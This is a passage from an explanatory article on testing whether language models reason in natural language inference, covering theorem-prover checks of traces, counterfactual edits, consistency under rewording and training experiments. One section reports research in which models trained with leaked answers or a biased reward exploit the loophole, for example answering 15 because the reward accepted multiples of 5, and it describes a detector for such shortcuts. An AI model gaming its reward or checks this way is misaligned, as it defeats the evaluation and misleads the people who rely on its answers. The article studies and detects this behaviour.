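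$$\forall x\,(K(x) \to D(x))$$

In words, anyone suspected of an unlawful killing is suspected of murder. This reverses the last of the four formulas, so the step resembles the reversed reasoning in GRACE. Someone may be suspected of both crimes, so the solver can't prove $\neg D(c)$ either, and the label is "neutral".

The solver doesn't determine whether the missing premise is true, and the premise is false in law but true if "murderer" is used loosely. The translation turns a vague disagreement about the trace into a specific one about a single sentence. The dispute over "optional" would arise before the solver starts, because whoever translates "isn't needed" has to choose between its two meanings.

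*VeriCoT* (2025) describes a way to automate this check for a whole trace. The program turns each step into a formula $F_i$ and uses a solver called Z3 to compare it with $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$, the formulas established so far. The step passes if $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ entails $F_i$, and it is a contradiction if $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ entails $\neg F_i$. If neither holds, the program searches the context for further premises $P_i$ such that

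$$\mathcal{F}_{i-1} \cup \{P_i\} \models F_i$$

The program labels a step "ungrounded" if it finds no suitable premises, and "untranslatable" if it can't produce a usable formula. The captain's step would be ungrounded unless the program found support for treating manslaughter as murder. If the program wrongly added that premise itself, the step would pass, so someone should read the added premises as well as the verdict.

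### What a solver rejects and accepts

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested a related method with five language models on four sets of logic problems. The labels are "true" (entailment), "false" (contradiction) and, in three of the sets, "uncertain" (neutral). A model writes a series of steps, names the premises or earlier steps that support each one, and proposes a label. A theorem prover, which searches for formal proofs, then checks each step separately.

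The prover accepted 93% of the steps in the three sets with all three labels. It rejected only 2.8% of the steps that the models described as applying a single "if ... then" rule, but 28.7% of the restatements. Many NLI inferences are restatements, so a prover would probably reject a larger share of NLI steps. Canoğlu and Qara left out SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI because the items in those datasets lack the explicit logical structure the method requires.

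The prover rejected some steps that most people would accept. One model concluded that Beijing isn't in southern China because it is in northern China. The prover rejected this because no premise ruled out a city being in both. The captain's step would also fail because a premise is missing, but an ordinary reader would supply the premise about Beijing and should refuse the one about manslaughter. Someone who can judge the missing premise therefore has to review each rejection.

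An accepted step isn't always reliable either, because the prover checks only whether it follows from the statements cited to support it, and those can include rejected steps. On FOLIO, the dataset with the most natural language, 12.8% of accepted steps relied on a rejected one. A reader would need every step behind a conclusion to pass before trusting it.

First-order logic, which both methods use, also has trouble with rules that allow exceptions. *LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language in which an exception can override a general rule, and applies it to NLI questions about contracts, tax law and clinical trials. The program discards any formulas that don't compile, and a language model chooses the final label guided by the rest, so the formulas may make its answer more reliable but don't prove it.

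### Proofs from contradictory premises

Canoğlu and Qara also used the prover to change labels. When a language model answered "uncertain", the prover tried to prove the hypothesis from the premises and the accepted steps. If that failed, it tried to prove the opposite. It changed 378 labels, and 52 of the new labels were wrong.

In 41 of those 52 cases, the formulas contradicted each other. Contradictory premises entail every conclusion, because they can't all be true together and so there can be no counterexample. Since the prover tried to prove the hypothesis first, all 41 labels became "true". Another 28 changes relied on contradictory formulas but happened to match the gold label.

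Most of the contradictions came from translation. In one problem, everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. The other premises imply that Michelle thinks outside the box but can't express herself. The "or" was meant as "one or the other but not both", so Michelle must do both, and the rule doesn't apply to her. It was translated as "one or the other or both", which made the formulas contradictory. The prover then "proved" that Michelle is creative, although the gold label was "false".

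The obvious remedy is to refuse any proof from contradictory formulas. On ProverQA, the set where nearly all of them occurred, this would raise the share of changed labels that are correct from 78.4% to 96.4%. But it would lower overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. The published counts explain why. Refusing these proofs would return 66 answers to "uncertain":

| Gold label | Answers | Current answer, "true" | Answer after refusal, "uncertain" |
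|---|---|---|---|
| True | 27 | Right | Wrong |
| False | 28 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Uncertain | 11 | Wrong | Right |

The method would lose 27 right answers and gain 11, a net loss of 16 out of 1,050, even though none of the 27 proofs gave any reason to prefer "true" to "false". The same formulas would have proved the opposite if the prover had tried that first.

A developer who compared the two versions by label accuracy would therefore keep the one that accepts meaningless proofs. Training with a label reward would also favor accepting such proofs.

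## Changing the question to expose a shortcut

A tester can look for a shortcut by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes when it should. This doesn't involve reading the trace, so it doesn't require the competent judge or reliable translation into logic needed to check every step.

Some changes leave the logic intact. "Ana is taller than Raj, and Tom is taller than Ana" means the same as the earlier premise, so a model that reasons about heights should still conclude that Tom is taller than Raj. A model that assumes the first person named is the tallest will now pick Ana, and has no reason to put Tom above Raj. Other changes alter the logic. If the premise becomes "Tom is taller than Ana, and Raj is taller than Ana", it no longer shows whether Tom is taller than Raj, so the label should change to "neutral". The model that relies on name order would still answer "entailment".

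A tester needs both kinds of change. A model that always answers "entailment" will be consistent however the tester rewords a question, so only a change in the question's logic will expose it.

### Removing or editing the premise

The simplest change is to delete the premise. Most hypotheses then have no support, so the label should be "neutral". If a model still gives the original gold label much more often than chance, the hypothesis must contain a cue. Classifiers trained only on the hypotheses revealed such cues in the early datasets. The test is less conclusive for a model that writes out its reasoning. A blank premise is an unusual input, so the model may answer "neutral" because the premise is missing, yet still rely on the cue when the premise is present.

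Editing the premise avoids this problem. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers change the labels of 2,500 pairs from SNLI, making as small an edit as possible to each pair. In one task the workers could edit only the premise, and in another only the hypothesis. Other workers then checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. In one pair, the premise was about a girl who "has a tennis ball in her left pocket", and the hypothesis was that she had a ball in her pocket. A worker deleted the mention of the pocket from the premise, which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

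The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of two classifiers trained on the whole of SNLI.

| Classifier | Original pairs | Edited hypothesis | Edited premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the hypothesis | 69.0 | 53.2 | 15.4 |
| BERT, sees both sentences | 90.4 | 74.3 | 54.3 |

Always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. The hypothesis-only classifier scored far below that on the edited premises because the hypothesis and its cue stayed the same while the label changed. BERT's drop of 36 points suggests that it relied on such cues too. The edited pairs may also be harder, but difficulty can't explain the whole drop, since BERT scored 66% on the edited premises after training on just 3,300 such pairs. Some of that score may come from the editors' habits, which would appear in both the training and test pairs.

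Counter-NLI, one of the test sets that Miralles-González and colleagues used, serves the same purpose.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that small edits may change only a few of the features that determine a label, especially if editors fall back on simple patterns. If most editors add or remove a negation, the resulting test will hardly cover quantities or word meanings.

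Language models can now write the edits, but someone still has to check them. *iFlip* (2026) describes a method that revises an edit over several rounds. In one example, the method has to edit a hypothesis so that it contradicts a premise about a man in a robe making designs on dirt ground. The first attempt only replaced "outside" with "outdoors". The second described a man cleaning a carpet indoors, and the classifier labeled it "contradiction". The third added that a man in a robe was making designs outside at the same time, and the classifier went back to "neutral". That label seems right, because one man can clean a carpet while another draws in the dirt. A test that used the intended label without checking it would have counted "neutral" as an error.

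### Taking away the hint

A tester who suspects a particular shortcut can remove it and ask again. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, use this idea to define shortcut reasoning. They count a trace as a shortcut if its answer passes the check only while a hint or loophole is present. They studied three settings, using questions about mathematics and code:

- Explicit hint: the prompt claims that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain value, which is the right one.
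- Implicit hint: the model goes through GRPO training on prompts that leak the answer. In mathematics, the answer appears as the question's number.
- Reward bias: the check used in GRPO training also accepts some wrong answers. In mathematics, it accepts any number divisible by 5.

In the first two settings, the researchers removed the hint and ran the model again. In the third, they put the same answer through an unbiased check.

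This definition is practical, but it measures reliance on a shortcut only approximately. A model that can solve a problem half the time may succeed with the hint and fail without it by luck. A model that copies the hint but could have solved the problem without it will look faithful. In the third setting, an ordinary mistake counts as a shortcut if the resulting answer happens to be divisible by 5.

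Removing a hint also requires knowing what it is, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a sign of shortcuts that doesn't depend on this. After each step of a trace, they cut the reasoning short and made the model begin its answer, much as the truncation measures do. They then calculated how concentrated the model's probabilities were for the next token:

$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. The score is 0 when the model is certain of one token and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. With three equally likely labels, for example, it is −1.10. Zhang and colleagues plotted the score over the whole trace and took the area under the curve, which is larger when the model becomes certain early. Shortcut responses tended to show high confidence near the beginning, while in other responses confidence built up gradually. They call this early confidence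 premature answer commitment.

The table compares the detector's F1 scores with those of two others for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In one, GPT-4o reads the response and judges whether it took a shortcut. The other, an earlier method called TRACE, samples eight answers at a time to estimate how much of the reasoning the model needed.

| Setting | GPT-4o reads the response | TRACE | Early confidence |
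|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, explicit hint | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, implicit hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, reward bias | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, explicit hint | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Code, implicit hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Code, reward bias | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The early-confidence detector was about as good as TRACE in two of the three mathematics settings, better in most of the other settings, and more than ten times faster. Having GPT-4o read the response worked worst overall, but this was a weak version of that approach. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the prompt that Zhang and colleagues published has a slot for the response but not for the question, where the hint would be.

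The detector's scores may also be lower in practice. The researchers chose its cut-off using responses they had already labelled, which wouldn't be possible for an unknown shortcut. They also found shortcuts harder to detect when a model had only begun to use them during training.

Early confidence would be harder to interpret in NLI. The mathematics questions were all challenging, but many NLI items are so easy that a model could have good reason to be sure of the label immediately. The detector would also miss some of the errors that matter most here. For example, a model might become confident in "entailment" only after writing that manslaughter is a form of unlawful killing. Its confidence would then rise late, as it would with a sound argument.

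### The same problem in different words

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models solve a problem consistently when only its presentation changes. Each problem describes a line of people by comparing neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A program creates an equivalent version by rewording some of the statements, such as changing "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy", and reshuffling the statements and the list of names. The researchers used lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of versions at each length.

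For each pair, a model can get both versions right, both wrong, or only one right. If $R$, $D$ and $U$ are the shares of these outcomes, the average accuracy is

$$\bar{A} = R + \frac{U}{2}, \qquad R + D + U = 1$$

Accuracy therefore gives half credit for every pair on which the model succeeds in one wording and fails in the other. The accuracies on the two versions, $A_0$ and $A_1$, don't determine how often the model gets both right. They only limit it:

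$$\max(0,\, A_0 + A_1 - 1) \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; \min(A_0, A_1)$$

GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original versions and 72% on the rewritten ones. It solved both versions of 55% of the problems, though with those scores the figure could have been anywhere from 42% to 70%. The next table gives the results in percent for six models over all lengths. The models answered "yes" or "no" with little or no reasoning beforehand.

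| Model | Original right | Rewritten right | Both right | Same answer to both versions | Same answer to a repeated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 89.8 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 81.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 72.1 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 72.5 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0 | 72.0 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
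| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 55.6 | 53.3 | 33.2 | 57.3 | 64.8 |

Accuracy on the original versions was higher than the share of problems solved in both versions, and the gap was largest on long problems. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right but solved both versions of only 56.8% of the problems.

The last column shows that rewording causes only some of the inconsistency. Because the models' output is partly random, they sometimes gave different answers to exactly the same prompt. GPT-5-mini did so a quarter of the time, and rewording the problem raised its rate of disagreement only to a third. Tests of this kind on NLI models should therefore repeat the original question as well as reword it.

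GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers only reshuffled the statements, but it fell from 93% to 84% when they rewrote every statement to use "behind".

Reasoning before answering greatly improved accuracy. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 77% of the original versions right. At its highest reasoning effort, it got more than 99% of both versions right on lines of up to 1,024 people. But with 2,048 people and a different mix of rewritten statements, it got 94% of the original versions right and only 65% of the rewritten ones.

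Consistency alone isn't a sign of reasoning. When Jiang and Zhai disabled four attention heads in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it gave the same answer to both versions of a question 93% of the time instead of 81%, but its accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points.

Rewording a question can also leave a shortcut intact. An earlier version of the program listed the names in the order people stood, so a model could read the answer from the list without using the statements. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on those problems got almost every question right in both the original and reworded forms. After the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy was 62% on the original questions and 66% on the reworded ones.

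### Can training use these changes?

Jiang and Zhai also tried to train a model to be more consistent. They used GRPO on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with problems about relations such as height and age, and rewarded each answer as follows:

$$r_i = c_i + \tfrac{1}{2} b_i, \qquad b_i = \max\{0,\; a_i - [q^2 + (1-q)^2]\}$$

$c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and $a_i$ is the share of the model's answers to other versions of the problem that match this answer. $q$ is the share of "yes" answers across all versions, so the bracket is the agreement we would expect by chance.

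The trained model did much better on "in front of" and "behind", which it had not seen in training. Its accuracy on the original versions rose from 56% to 81%, and it gave the same answer to both versions 73% of the time, up from 57%. A run with another random seed reached 78% and 67%.

But the agreement bonus had no effect on these results. GRPO compared each answer only with three others to the same version of the problem. Within each group, all right answers earned the same reward, and all wrong answers earned the same lower reward. The bonus changed the gap between these two rewards, but GRPO cancelled that change when it divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if three of four answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73, whatever the size of the gap.

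The researchers then changed the method so that the bonus could matter, comparing all sixteen answers to the four versions of a problem and leaving out the division. They ran this with and without the bonus, using two random seeds. The bonus raised agreement between versions by 1.8 percentage points with one seed and 0.2 with the other. Changing the seed alone moved agreement by 1.3 to 2.8 points, so the bonus brought no consistent gain. Jiang and Zhai explain that when a model's answers to a problem differed, the majority was almost always right. Rewarding agreement with the majority therefore pushed the model in nearly the same direction as rewarding correct answers.

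Adding altered problems to the training data has shown more promise. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems with four possible conclusions, only one of which follows from the stated facts and rules. They started with a complete proof of each conclusion, then broke three of the proofs by removing or negating one randomly chosen statement in each. Each wrong option is therefore only one statement short of a proof, and a model can't easily rule it out without checking for the missing step.

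They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward that depended only on choosing the right option in the right format. It learned to solve problems with longer and longer proofs. The number of training steps $T$ needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with the depth of the proof $D$ as

$$T \propto D^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ was 1.05 for problems with only "if ... then" rules, so doubling the depth took about twice as much training. For problems that also used "and", "or", "not" and "for all", $\gamma$ was 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much. Training on the richer problems also raised the model's average score on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks from 49% to 60%.

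This is good evidence that an answer-only reward can extend a model's reasoning when shortcuts rarely earn the reward. However, the main experiments scored only answers, not reasoning traces, and the models trained on the deepest proofs could only guess on proofs about three times as deep as those in training. The method would also be hard to apply to ANLI, whose items don't come with proofs that a program could break.

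### A constructed test for "optional"

A few altered questions could also show how a model understands "optional". The following test is hypothetical, and the answers in the table are predictions, not results.

The test pairs four premises with three hypotheses. In the first three premises, a guide to dyeing roses calls a dethorning tool "optional", calls it "required", or says to use it "if desired". The fourth is blank. The hypotheses are "You don't have to use the tool", "People who follow the guide don't use the tool" and "You must not use the tool". Following the guide means doing everything it requires. None of the hypotheses contains the ambiguous phrase "isn't needed".

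Imagine three models. Model A reads "optional" as "not required". Model B understands the other phrases but reads "optional" as a negation, like "leave this out". Model C always answers "entailment".

| Premise | Hypothesis | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional | Don't have to use it | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| Optional | Followers don't use it | Neutral | Entailment | Entailment |
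| Optional | Must not use it | Contradiction | Entailment | Entailment |
| Required | Don't have to use it | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Required | Followers don't use it | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Required | Must not use it | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| If desired | Don't have to use it | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| If desired | Followers don't use it | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
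| If desired | Must not use it | Contradiction | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Blank | Don't have to use it | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
| Blank | Followers don't use it | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
| Blank | Must not use it | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |

Model A's answers are correct. All three models give the right label in the first row, which is the closest to the published item, so we can't distinguish them using that item alone. Model B gets 10 of the 12 items right (83%) despite completely misunderstanding one word, which we couldn't see from its score alone. The mistake becomes obvious when we compare "optional" with "if desired", because Model B answers differently even though they mean the same thing here.

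Model C's lean towards entailment is extreme. A model with a milder lean might wrongly choose entailment only where the right answer is "neutral". It would wrongly accept the claim that people who follow the guide don't use an optional tool, but unlike Model B, it would reject the claim that they must not use the tool.

Jiang and Zhai borrow a distinction from cognitive science that fits Model B well. Reasoning to an interpretation means working out what a problem means, and reasoning from an interpretation means drawing conclusions from it. Model B fails at the first. It reads "optional" as "leave this out", and all three of its conclusions about the optional tool would follow if that reading were correct.

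A proper test would repeat each item many times and replace the dethorning tool with other things, such as an optional ingredient or an optional form. Giving the items to the model before and after label training would show whether the training changed its answers. If the training mostly moved the "followers don't use it" items from neutral to entailment, that would suggest the model had lowered its standard for entailment.

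### When to credit a model with reasoning

We have good reason to think a model reached a label by reasoning if the steps in its trace are valid, the label depends on those steps, and the model still does well when the question changes. A model can meet any one of these conditions without the others.

| Case | Valid steps? | Answer depends on them? | Stable under change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out that two terms contribute 1 and 15, then gives their sum as 15 | Yes, until the answer | No | Unknown |
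| "The premise names Tom first, so Tom is the tallest" | No | Yes | No |
| "Amy is in front of Bob, so she is in front of Dan" | No | Yes | Yes, within the test |
| Follows a chain of "in front of" correctly but fails with "behind" | Yes, in one wording | Yes | No |

(The last three rows are illustrations and assume that the model really used the reasoning shown.)

The first case comes from Zhang and colleagues. The model had to find the constant term (the part without an $x$) of $(1-\frac{1}{x})^6(1+x^2)$, which is 1 + 15 = 16. It found the 1 and the 15 and wrote that adding them gives the constant term, but answered 15. During training, it had earned reward for any multiple of 5.

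In the third case, the step is invalid because Dan could be standing ahead of Amy. But Jiang and Zhai's questions are always about the two ends of the line, so if a person named in a question is in front of anyone, that person must be first in line. A model could use this rule to answer every question from a single statement, however the program rewords it. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut. Questions about people in the middle of the line would expose it.

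The last case is different because the model may have reasoned well on the first wording. Unlike validity and dependence, which concern a single response, stability concerns what the model can do in general. A failure on the second wording doesn't make the reasoning on the first invalid, but it means we shouldn't expect the same quality on the next question.

One objection to these conditions is that people wouldn't meet them either. People rely on heuristics, change their answers when a question is reworded, and often justify a decision after making it. Jiang and Zhai's condition is especially strict, since it requires a right answer to every version of a problem at every length. Someone who lost track of a line of 1,024 people would fail it, yet we wouldn't conclude that they don't understand "in front of". Jiang and Zhai caution that failing their test doesn't mean a model lacks all useful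 reasoning abilities.

The objection is a good reason not to demand perfection, and to give people the same questions before drawing conclusions about a model. But it matters whether a reasoner can set a heuristic aside when it gives the wrong answer, as the crowd workers on HANS mostly could and the older classifiers could not. A heuristic that people share can still lead to an invalid step, such as inferring murder from manslaughter.
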